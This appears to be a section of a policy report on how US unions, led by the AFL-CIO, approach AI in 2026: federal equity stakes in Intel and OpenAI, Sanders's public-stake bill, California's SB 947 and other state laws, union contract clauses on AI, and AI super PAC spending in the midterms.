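The government's stake in Intel has risen from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, but no budget document shows the increase. Federal budget rules treat share purchases as spending and have almost no way to record what comes back, according to research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations that Roytburg cited. The government's holdings are spread across at least four agencies, and the Council keeps the most complete public list of them.

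This is unusual for a public investment fund. A scholar of sovereign wealth funds wrote in Fortune that laws normally specify how such funds receive money and when anyone may withdraw it. A Council on Foreign Relations article on critical minerals defended some of the stakes as necessary for national security, but said Washington was assembling its portfolio before it had a coherent framework for managing it. The present stakes have no oversight comparable to that of the 2008 and 2009 bank and auto rescues, which had a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits.

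The government would have to collect dividends or sell shares to pay anyone. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council's list, told Patterson and Mallaby that officials spend most of their time choosing investments and very little on how to get out of them. Patterson pointed out that a large sale would push down the price, hurting both the company and the government. This difficulty can be overcome, since the government sold its GM shares gradually and had none left by about 2013.

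If the government sold the whole Intel stake at the July price and divided the $33 billion gain equally, each American would receive about $97. Congress could instead spend the money on programs such as unemployment insurance or retraining, which the AFL-CIO wants for workers displaced by AI. The Intel deal doesn't require either use of the money.

The government's share of Intel is also getting smaller. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Intel planned to sell new stock, at first $15 billion and then $20 billion, and that the government decided not to buy any. At roughly the July share price, the sale would reduce the government's stake from 9.9% to about 9.5%. The public wouldn't lose money, but it would own less of any future growth. Sanders's bill avoids this by giving the fund matching shares whenever a company issues stock.

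Shuler was therefore wrong that Trump's stakes never materialize, but largely right that they haven't benefited working people. It may be too early to judge, since the Intel stake was less than a year old at the time of the interview. A strong Intel may eventually employ more people, but the deal doesn't commit it to doing so.

### Would Trump restrain the companies?

Shuler's second objection was that Trump wouldn't protect people from the AI companies. His record on workers supports her. In his framework for a federal AI law, he offered no protection against discrimination at work and asked Congress to override state rules.

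But Trump's administration does restrain AI companies in other ways. It forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline, and in early July it was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The government did not need shares to do this. It has not used its power over AI companies to impose the protections that unions want, and owning shares would not change that unless Trump's priorities changed.

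The equity plans could even make matters worse, because a company waiting for permission to sell its product has a reason to please the people who decide. Patterson recalled that Hillman had called an OpenAI stake closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. Mallaby thought OpenAI mainly wanted to show investors that the government supported it and would steer contracts to it.

This happened at Intel, according to a New York Times story that Mallaby described. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Tan called Lutnick before announcing the August stock sale. The government is formally a passive investor in Intel, but it has considerable informal influence and has used some of it to find the company customers.

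Trump's own investments also raise questions. Roytburg reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that Trump's children manage the trust that holds his assets. Even so, it is hard to expect a union leader to trust a private deal between this president and the AI companies.

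This objection is much weaker against public ownership in general than against a deal made by Trump, because his term ends in January 2029. The AFL-CIO is campaigning on AI for the 2028 election, when it hopes to elect someone friendlier. The objection still partly applies to the Sanders bill. If the bill became law while Trump was in office, he would nominate the first commissioners from Congress's lists, and their terms would run well into the next presidency.

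### Are the returns less important than how companies make them?

Mueller worded this third reason and Shuler replied "Yeah," which is weak evidence that the federation doesn't care about the returns. In the same interview, Shuler complained about companies taking all the profits and about "how the concentration of wealth has been building." The convention had also just demanded that workers share in the gains. Shuler more likely thinks that money isn't enough if workers have no say in how companies use AI.

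On that reading, a stake like the one in Intel would be a poor model for AI. The government would have a financial interest in high profits but almost no power over how the company made them, because it would have promised to vote with the company's managers.

Sanders's plan is different because the fund would hold half the votes, giving it considerable power over how companies make their returns. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the commission would use those votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people." The fund's directors could put worker welfare ahead of profit. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, from a center-right think tank that opposes the bill, notes that these directors and any other board members who agreed with them would be immune from liability for doing so. The board of an AI company could refuse to sell software that fires people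 without human review, and shareholders could not sue the directors over the lost sales.

But it would be public control rather than control by workers. Shuler wanted "workers [to be] the ones driving this." Labor would have only one of the commission's seven seats, so a union might persuade the commission but could not count on a majority. The commission would have to work with the secretary of labor, whom the president also appoints.

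Most of the workers Shuler represents also don't work for an AI company. Suppose an insurance company uses OpenAI's software to score its clerks' phone calls and fires clerks with low scores. The fund would own half of OpenAI but no part of the insurer. It could get OpenAI to forbid such use in its contracts with customers, but OpenAI would struggle to check how each customer handled dismissals, and the insurer could switch to a model that it downloads and runs itself. A state law or a union contract would bind the insurer directly, whichever software it used.

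The gap is widest at companies that both develop AI and employ many people. The bill would require Amazon to split off its AI business. The public would then own half of that business but have no votes in the company that runs the warehouses, where software already sets the pace of many people's work. The separation makes the tax fairer to owners of the non-AI businesses, but a union would probably most want the public to have votes in the warehouse company.

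American Action Forum also objects that the government's directors would sit on the boards of competing companies with the same instructions. Antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because they might stop competing. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that prohibition when all the directors share the same goals. A union would welcome some coordination. If every AI company required customers to have a person review dismissals, none would lose business by being stricter than the others. It is unclear whether the bill would permit such a rule, whereas a law requiring the same of every company would avoid that uncertainty.

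### Equity and guardrails together

Congress could create a public stake in AI companies and also regulate them, since laws apply to a company no matter who owns it. Sanders supports both a public stake and strict limits on AI.

Critics worry that a government will go easy on companies in which it owns shares. Mallaby said it might want to help such a company even against the national interest. Lutnick's calls on behalf of Intel show that the concern is reasonable, since the government was acting as a salesman with a stake of only about 10%.

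A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government only a modest financial incentive to regulate the company lightly. A rule on workplace software that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the government $425 million, or $1.25 per American. That is hardly enough to decide policy, although officials may care more about the embarrassment of a falling share price than about the money. Sanders's plan would make the incentive much larger, but it would also give the government much more power to change what the companies do.

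The worry also applies less to the states, where the federation does much of its legislative work. Massachusetts or Illinois would own none of the federal government's shares, so neither would lose dividends by regulating AI. But unions would face the danger that the federal government had one more reason to override state laws that lowered the value of its investment. If Congress sets up a fund, the AFL-CIO could reasonably ask that the same law guarantee states' right to keep regulating AI at work.

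### Other unions and the auto workers' experience

No union appears to have taken a public position on the Sanders bill. Shuler and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers (UAW) stood beside Sanders in April, before he announced his plan. Axios reported that Fain complained then that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits." The "Support for this Bill" section of the bill's summary quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk on related ideas but names no union.

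Unions that stayed silent on the bill did not necessarily oppose it. The bill had little chance of passing, so they had little to gain by taking a side. They may also have been cautious because the fund would pay union members no more than anyone else, and pension funds that hold technology stocks would lose money at first. By contrast, National Nurses United endorsed Sanders's moratorium bill, which also had little chance of passing but would have stopped something its members were already fighting.

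The UAW has the most direct experience of what shares can do for workers. In the 2009 rescues, a trust that pays for retired auto workers' health care accepted stock in place of part of the cash that General Motors and Chrysler owed it. It received 55% of Chrysler and 17.5% of GM's common stock, plus preferred shares and a note from GM. Even as Chrysler's majority owner, it could choose only one director, and the terms it had accepted gave it almost no other say in how either company operated. The trust was legally separate from the union, and its duty was to retirees, not current workers. It sold its GM shares over the following years, and in January 2014 Fiat bought the last of its Chrysler stake in a deal worth $4.35 billion. The shares helped to pay for health care, as intended, but didn't give auto workers control of their employers.

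### The equity talks from July 2026

In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the stake OpenAI had proposed giving the government was 5%, and that the talks were at an early stage. Sam Altman had reportedly raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The stake would be worth $42.5 billion, almost exactly as much as the government's Intel stake was worth that month. But the government had bought its Intel shares with grant money, while OpenAI's would be a gift.

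OpenAI wanted the other leading AI companies to give up similar stakes. OpenAI declined to comment on the proposal, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, Tom's Hardware reported. Their absence was a serious obstacle because, if OpenAI gave up shares alone, its owners would bear a cost that its competitors' owners didn't, and the company might expect favors in return. If the competitors joined to avoid being at a disadvantage with the government, the plan would not really be voluntary.

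Altman had sought the June meeting with Sanders, in what Cappelletti and Kim (2026) called "a surprising private overture." Sanders said afterward that the two sides were discussing "two very different things," according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026), and the 5% offer did not bring them closer.

The administration hadn't decided who would receive the money. Bessent wanted to put the shares into "Trump accounts," the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. The choice is important for unions because if the shares went only into children's accounts, a 50-year-old clerk who lost a job to AI would get nothing from them directly.

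Mallaby calculated what a generous version of the accounts would pay. If the government took 5% of the 12 largest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, and divided the shares among everyone under 18, each would get a one-time sum of a little under $20,000. Mallaby thought this far too little to make up for a career of worse jobs and lower wages. Divided among all Americans, the same shares would come to somewhat more than $4,000 each. Both figures depend on all 12 companies taking part, but only OpenAI had offered anything.

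Two other ideas come closer to what the AFL-CIO calls guarantees. Anthropic's proposal to extend such accounts to adults would give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI, Axios reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a levy on AI companies that would direct money to displaced workers. The levy would not require public ownership, but Congress would have to pass it.

The legal basis for federal stakes was also in doubt. In March an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued over the 2025 deal, calling it an illegal and "extortionary" seizure. The Commerce Department had the case moved from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations supported the challenge on the grounds that shareholders were doing what Congress seemed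 unable to do. Of the agencies holding stakes, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own equity, and Congress granted it for projects abroad.

A win for Paisner wouldn't automatically rule out a gift from OpenAI, because the suit is about shares that the government allegedly demanded in return for grants. It could still make officials more careful about accepting shares from a company that needs their approval. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would have given the existing stakes a legal framework. Patterson expected Congress to do nothing about the matter before the midterms.

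The Sanders bill did not get far either. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on June 18, the day he introduced it. As of mid-August, it had no further recorded action and no sponsor besides Sanders.

None of the equity plans seems to have been finalized by early December 2026. There was no announced transfer of shares from OpenAI or any other leading AI developer, no executive order creating an AI fund, and no known hearing on the Sanders bill. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

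## The AFL-CIO's other route: state laws and union contracts

As an alternative to giving the public shares in AI companies, Liz Shuler proposed winning rules on AI in state legislatures and union contracts. She told Mueller that the AFL-CIO would use its local labor councils to have members press their state legislators, as it had in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York. The most important law since then is from California, a state Shuler didn't mention, and doesn't take effect until July 2027.

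The federation's task force on state laws began preparing in the summer of 2025. It planned to draft model bills based on laws and proposals in states such as California and Massachusetts, and to help unions bargain over AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Shuler later joined labor leaders from Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina in Sacramento to call for state rules, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*.

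The out-of-state guests had no say over California's laws, but all four states matter in presidential politics, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seemed likely to run. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had told Newsom their support would depend on nine AI bills. Newsom signed seven.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management, SB 7, in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the veto message, in which Newsom agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools. He also wanted employers to remain free to reward workers based mainly on customer ratings.

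The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a narrower version, SB 947, in 2026. It no longer required employers to notify workers or job applicants before using the software, and it did not cover customer ratings. The Assembly passed it by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on September 30.

Suppose a California insurer uses software to score its clerks' phone calls, and the software recommends firing a clerk. California's SB 947 bars the insurer from relying solely on the software (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If the insurer relies "primarily" on the software, a person has to corroborate the decision, perhaps by listening to the calls or reading the clerk's personnel file. If that person can't corroborate the score,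 or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the insurer may not use it against the clerk.

When the insurer tells the clerk about the decision, it must also state in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the result. The clerk can then ask for a description of the personal data the software used. The insurer may not retaliate against a clerk who asks.

The law applies to private and public employers, including cities and school districts. It exempts some aircraft and defense work and doesn't cover independent contractors. The review rule applies only to discipline and dismissal, whereas the AFL-CIO's principles also cover hiring, pay and schedules. The principles also call for a right to appeal, which the law doesn't give the clerk.

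The unions' coalition cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers, let it decide without human input. If the survey is accurate, the ban on relying "solely" on software would affect a fairly small group, so most of the law's effect will depend on what "primarily" means, which the law doesn't define. An employer could claim that the software's score was only one of several considerations, and then it wouldn't owe the clerk a review or a notice.

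### Enforcement and cost

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. An early version also let workers sue for damages, but lawmakers removed that right, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They also made enforcement by the commissioner optional rather than required. Workers may still be able to sue under an older California law that lets employees seek some labor penalties on the state's behalf.

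In a lawsuit or hearing, the state must first show that the employer used software to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the software. This helps workers, who rarely know how an employer reached a decision. But the clause that shifts the burden of proof mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions and leaves out dismissals. Deactivation means shutting a driver or courier out of an app, and the drafters had removed the word elsewhere when they dropped contractors from the bill. The wording looks like an editing mistake, though an employer's lawyer could still try to argue that the burden doesn't shift in dismissal cases.

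The penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager who costs the company $60 an hour needs an hour to check a case, skipping the check saves $60 and risks $500, so breaking the law saves money on average if the chance of a penalty is below 12%. The state can also ask a court for punitive damages and attorneys' fees, which would raise the expected cost for a large employer that systematically ignored the law.

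Business groups argued that even these limited duties would be expensive. In the most detailed estimate, CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, put the cost of the vetoed SB 7 at between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year, mostly for extra human resources staff. The estimate assumed that 2% of workers would ask to review their data. That is about 360,000 of California's roughly 18 million workers, at a cost of at least $1,450 each. A request might cost that much if it led to a full appeal, but probably not if the employer only had to print out a file.

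The estimate doesn't apply to SB 947, which has no appeals and requires only a description of the data. The chamber's coalition still opposed the bill in June, arguing that it would burden businesses of every size, expose them to lawsuits over any misstep and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The unions replied that employers could keep using the software as long as a person checked the most serious decisions. The unions have the stronger argument about the final text, because lawmakers later removed several of the most demanding provisions.

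### The other California laws

Newsom signed several narrower bills in September, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. Software scores her empathy, and she has struggled with it because she has a hoarse voice. Whether AB 1883 will help people like Pillion may depend on whether scoring empathy counts as inferring an emotion.

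SB 951 requires employers to tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI, and has the state study AI's effect on hiring. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a committee at one stage wanted the notices to cover cuts caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or automation. CalChamber (2026) objected that the bill would greatly expand the notices employers have to send. Compliance will be hard to check, because the employer knows best why it cut a job and may prefer to give a different reason.

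Some of the laws protect jobs directly. One bars California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and another requires the employees and contractors of public schools to be people. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. Unions sponsored all three, and each protects work that their members do. The university and school laws go further than SB 947, which lets an employer fully automate a clerk's job.

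Newsom vetoed two of the unions' bills, both about health care workers. But he signed AB 1979, which the nurses' union sponsored and which keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the state federation, said unions still had work to do in health care. Shuler called the new laws "an essential step forward" and said they had passed despite millions of dollars in corporate lobbying.

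### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts unions are backing a much stronger bill, the FAIR Act. It covers job applicants as well as employees, and it applies to hiring, pay and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal. An employer could not use software for these decisions until an independent auditor had tested it for bias and scientific validity, and the employer would need a new audit every year. The auditor could not have had ties to the employer or the software's maker in the previous five years. If the auditor found a discriminatory effect, the employer would have to stop using the software until it fixed the problem or justified the software in writing.

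The AFL-CIO's principles call for "meaningful" human review without defining it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025) defines it as review by someone who understands the software and its latest audit, has the authority to dispute or rerun a result, and has enough time to do the job. The reviewer must also consider other evidence, such as the employee's work.

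| | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed | FAIR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees | Employees and applicants |
| Notice before use | No | No | Ten business days |
| Human review | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data | Independent judgment, using other evidence |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Banned for employment decisions | Banned only to punish the use of legal rights | Banned |
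| Workers can sue for damages | No | No | Yes |

The attorney general would write rules under the FAIR Act, and workers could sue the company and its responsible managers personally, without waiting for an official to take up their case. A clerk who lost $10,000 in wages could recover that sum, another $20,000 in fixed damages, and legal fees. This liability would give employers a much stronger reason to comply than California's $500 penalty does.

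The bill would also burden employers much more. An employer that based a dismissal even partly on electronic monitoring would have to give the worker 30 days' notice. Cameras count as monitoring, so under a literal reading of the bill, a shop that filmed a cashier stealing would have to keep the cashier on for a month. A small restaurant might need a yearly outside audit of the software that plans its shifts. Lawmakers could fix both problems with exceptions for serious misconduct and simple tools.

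At a hearing in September 2025, technology industry representatives urged caution about the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Caution on Massachusetts AI, ‘Bossware’ Bills* (2025). Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, answered in the group's *Joint Committee on Advanced IT Hosts Hearing on bill to place guardrails* (2025) that the bill would let people "capitalize on" the useful side of AI while protecting their privacy and autonomy.

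The Senate version has been in the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means, since October 16, 2025 (LegiScan, *MA S35*, 2025). The House version went to the House Ways and Means Committee on December 24 (LegiScan, *MA H77*, 2025). When Newsom signed the California laws, Lynch said it was "time for Massachusetts to act." The legislature's two-year session ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to start again.

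New Jersey's branch of the AFL-CIO is campaigning for a bill with the same nickname. FAIR Act NJ (2026) says the bill would stop employers from using AI on workers' devices to spy on them when they're off the clock, and would protect workers from discrimination by AI.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois instead amended its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773, which has been in force since January 1, 2026, and covers nearly every employer in the state. Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, by race, sex, age or another protected characteristic in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. They may not use zip codes as a stand-in for these characteristics, and they must tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. A worker can file a complaint with the state's Department of Human Rights, and later sue.

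Lynch called California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace." That slightly understates Illinois's law, which addresses a different problem. If an insurer's software gave an Illinois clerk a low score because of an accent, the clerk might have a case for national-origin discrimination. The Illinois law would be of little help if the software confused two clerks' calls, because that isn't discrimination. California's law would at least require a person to check the score before the insurer used it to fire someone.

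New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices. At the end of August 2026, the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). It wouldn't restrict automated management, but the reports could show where AI is eliminating jobs, which would help unions decide what to ask for next.

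### The federal bills

A federal law could give workers in every state the same minimum protection. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports four bills, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*:

- The No Robot Bosses Act would forbid employers to rely exclusively on software for employment decisions. They would have to test the software for bias, disclose its use and have people oversee it.
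- The Stop Spying Bosses Act would make employers disclose how they monitor workers, and ban some kinds of monitoring, such as tracking union activity.
- The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness.
- The AI Civil Rights Act would prohibit discriminatory algorithms in important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Developers would need independent assessments of their systems.

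Lauren McFerran, who leads the institute and once chaired the National Labor Relations Board, told Axios that progress in Washington amounted to "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, complained that too many elected officials took credit "for holding a roundtable." Shuler made a similar complaint at the National Press Club in April: "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will."

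### The attempts to override state laws

The unions' state strategy would fail if Congress passed preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to get preemption into that year's defense bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from them. In its March 2026 framework, the White House again asked Congress to override state rules.

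Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national standard. An insurer with offices in 30 states could otherwise face 30 different notices and review procedures. But Congress could reduce that burden by passing a federal law as strict as California's. Unions generally want federal labor standards to be a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. Preemption makes the federal rule a maximum as well. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing protections of its own, there would be no rule.

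*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution from AFSCME's August convention, commits the public employees' union to oppose preemption and work for state and local AI laws. AFSCME said that Trump's order was "seeking to preempt virtually all state and local AI laws," and that technology companies were still lobbying the president and Congress. The order can't repeal a state law by itself; Congress has to pass preemption, or a court has to find that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Unless one of those happens, California's SB 947 will take effect on July 1, 2027.

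The threat of a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may already discourage governors and legislators from enacting state laws. It didn't stop Newsom from signing the bills. Shuler pointed out that he did so one day after Trump welcomed technology executives to the White House and praised "self-regulation."

A federal law that overrides state AI rules would not normally cancel an agreement between a union and an employer, because those agreements rest on federal labor law.

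### What unions have won in contracts

At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the union's contract requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Management has to notify the union and negotiate before it introduces a new AI tool, Axios reported. If ZeniMax wanted to use software to test games for bugs, for example, the testers could ask for training, limits on how the company used the software to judge them, and a promise about jobs. California's SB 947 doesn't give workers this chance to negotiate, because employers tell them about the software only after using it against them.

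A clause that bars a company from replacing workers with AI is harder to enforce than one that requires notice before AI is introduced. A company can stop hiring and let a team shrink as people leave, or blame a layoff on poor sales. The union would then have to persuade an arbitrator that AI was the real reason. The union can much more easily prove that the company started using a tool without giving notice.

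That happened at Politico, where the newsroom introduced AI tools that produced inaccurate reporting. The journalists' contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before bringing in AI that significantly affected their work. It also required human oversight of any AI used to gather news. The union took the company to arbitration and won in late 2025. Management dismantled the tools, according to Axios. The ruling was based on the contract, so the arbitrator didn't have to decide whether AI was good or bad for journalism.

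The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated contract terms that bar producers from replacing actors with digital replicas without the actors' consent. Under the video game contract that members ratified in 2025, performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that studios can't weaken the strike by using replicas to make new material.

NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss told Axios that the journalists' union has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. These clauses can apply only where an employer will bargain over AI. Federal law requires private employers to negotiate over wages, hours and working conditions, but lets them make some basic business decisions alone and bargain only over the effects. An employer may try to argue that adopting a new AI system is one of those decisions.

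Public employees are often in a weaker position than private-sector workers to bargain over AI. AFSCME says state and local employers call AI a "management right" to limit bargaining. It wants governments to recognize AI as a mandatory subject of bargaining, which an employer can't refuse to discuss. In Washington state, 25-year-old language in the law prevents public servants from bargaining over any new technology, according to the Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026). The resolution would commit the council to changing that language.

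### Retraining and a share of the gains

Retraining is harder to win from a single employer, because the worker may need skills for a job elsewhere. The Washington resolution therefore proposes a state program for people who lose their jobs to AI, and suggests paying for it with a tax on contracts and subscriptions that include AI. So much ordinary software now includes AI that the tax could cover nearly all business software, including programs that don't displace any workers.

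AFSCME also wants taxes on the AI industry to pay for retraining and support, like the federal program for workers displaced by imports. The proposal goes further than the AFL-CIO's June convention, which named no tax. Unlike the plans for a public wealth fund, it would direct the money to people harmed by AI rather than to every citizen.

Workers can also bargain for a direct share of the profits. Mueller asked Shuler about Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, where tens of thousands of workers had recently threatened to strike "over AI," as Mueller put it. Samsung makes memory chips for AI data centers, and its workers mainly wanted larger bonuses from the profits, rather than to keep AI out of their workplace. Samsung's domestic rival SK Hynix had set a precedent in September 2025, when it agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses and remove the cap on each worker's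 bonus.

Under that formula, a company with five workers and an operating profit of $10,000 would pay them $1,000, or $200 each. The workers would receive the money whether or not the company paid a dividend, whereas a public fund with shares in the company might have to wait years for one. They would get no bonus if the company made no profit, so they would share some of the owners' risk. The bonus would not give them a vote on how the company used its technology.

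Few American workers could copy this. The largest profits from AI go to chipmakers, cloud companies and software developers, and unions represent only 4.4% of Americans in computer occupations, according to Axios. A clerk at an insurer that buys AI from one of these companies has no claim on the seller's profits. If the software makes the insurer more profitable, the clerk's union could ask for a share of the gain, but it would first have to show how much of the profit came from AI. Samsung's workers had an easier case because they make the product that customers pay for.

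Shuler told Mueller that the AFL-CIO had been watching its "siblings overseas" and working with foreign unions on a common approach to AI safeguards. Asked whether more workers would prepare to walk out that year, she made no prediction and soon turned to the elections.

### How far the rules reach

California's SB 947 will cover many more people than any union contract. The state has roughly 18 million workers, more than the 16.5 million unions represent nationwide. Most of the workers the law protects, not counting contractors and the self-employed, have no union. But if an insurer has clerks doing the same job in California and Texas, the law protects only those in California.

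Union contracts cover fewer people than state laws but usually require more of the employer. The union can learn about a tool before the employer introduces it, and it has staff who know the contract and can file a grievance. A nonunion clerk in California has to recognize a possible violation alone and hope that the Labor Commissioner pursues it. Unions are also strongest in some of the occupations where AI is spreading. They represent about 36% of employees in education, training and libraries, Axios reported.

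State laws and union contracts can support each other. A union and an employer may opt out of SB 947 if their contract explicitly waives it and has its own protection from algorithmic management. An employer that dislikes the state's procedure can offer the union something better in exchange for a waiver. But a weak union could give away too much, since the law doesn't specify how strong the contract's protection has to be.

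Researchers close to the labor movement have proposed ways to extend bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, argues that workers need more power to balance their employers' as AI spreads. In November 2026, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommended sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry instead of one company at a time. It also recommended industry standards boards, which usually bring together workers, employers and officials to set minimum conditions. One agreement on call-scoring software could then cover every insurer. Sectoral bargaining on that scale would require major changes to federal labor law. Congress is unlikely to make them soon, since it has passed none of the four AI bills.

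There is still little evidence that any of these rules has changed what employers do. The clearest case is Politico's removal of its tools, which happened because the journalists had a specific clause to enforce. California's main law isn't in force yet, and the Illinois law has been in force for less than a year. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said there was "much more to be done." After July 2027, the notices that California employers send to dismissed workers should give the first indication of how often employers rely on software to fire people. If very few workers receive one, employers may be leaving these decisions to people, or they may have decided that their software is never the primary reason for a dismissal.

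## AI in the 2026 midterm campaign and its results

Congress had passed none of the AI bills the AFL-CIO wanted, so the federation had a strong interest in who would control it after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats won both houses, and union households preferred them by a much wider margin than in 2024. But the federation's campaign was largely about prices, and AI ranked near the bottom when pollsters asked voters to name their most important issue.

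### What the unions campaigned on

In April, Liz Shuler promised to press politicians of both parties on AI. By her annual State of the Unions speech on September 1, her main economic theme was the cost of living. Gruenberg reported in *State of the Unions* (2026) that members thought "shit's too expensive." Shuler cited a new poll in which 94% of workers said costs were too high, and four in five said their pay wasn't keeping up with groceries, rent, child care and gas. The federation's May poll had found almost the same level of agreement on human review of firings. Gruenberg's account of the speech doesn't mention AI, though Shuler may have touched on it.

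From Labor Day to the election, AFL-CIO volunteers reached nearly 15 million voters through home visits, phone calls and workplace outreach, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats widen lead among union households in midterm elections* (2026). The early canvassing scripts included questions about living costs but nothing about AI. Unless later scripts were very different, most of this outreach was general turnout work.

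Shuler announced 50,000 "election protectors" at the June convention, where many speakers talked about defending democracy, as Gruenberg wrote in *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (2026). The federation planned to send these members to key states to protect the vote and the count. Gruenberg mentioned the possibility of immigration agents at polling places and efforts by Trump's allies to restrict voting by mail. These dangers don't involve AI, though one of the AFL-CIO's AI principles calls for penalties for deepfakes that undermine elections.

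Unions can also ask candidates for specific promises. In Texas, the Communications Workers asked them to sign a "Contract with Working Texans," according to Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for ‘Many vs. Mighty’ Midterms* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, a labor lawyer and union member, signed it and became the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990. The AFL-CIO's warning about siding with Big Tech lacks a concrete test. A similar pledge could provide one, such as a promise to vote for human review of firings.

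According to Labor Notes, unions campaigned for Medicare for All, a higher minimum wage, union rights, immigrant rights, an end to war, and taxes on the rich. Its list doesn't include AI. On this evidence, the federation raised AI much more in its lobbying and summits than in its conversations with voters.

### The AI industry's money

AI companies and their investors were more willing to support or oppose candidates over AI. They worked mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Using a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That figure dates from two days after the election, so later filings may change it.

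The cryptocurrency industry spent about twice as much as the AI industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put their combined spending at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. The federal total also leaves out state elections, where Meta, Google and others had spent more than $20 million by August, according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. The state spending is smaller but may matter more to the AFL-CIO, which puts most of its hopes for AI laws in the states.

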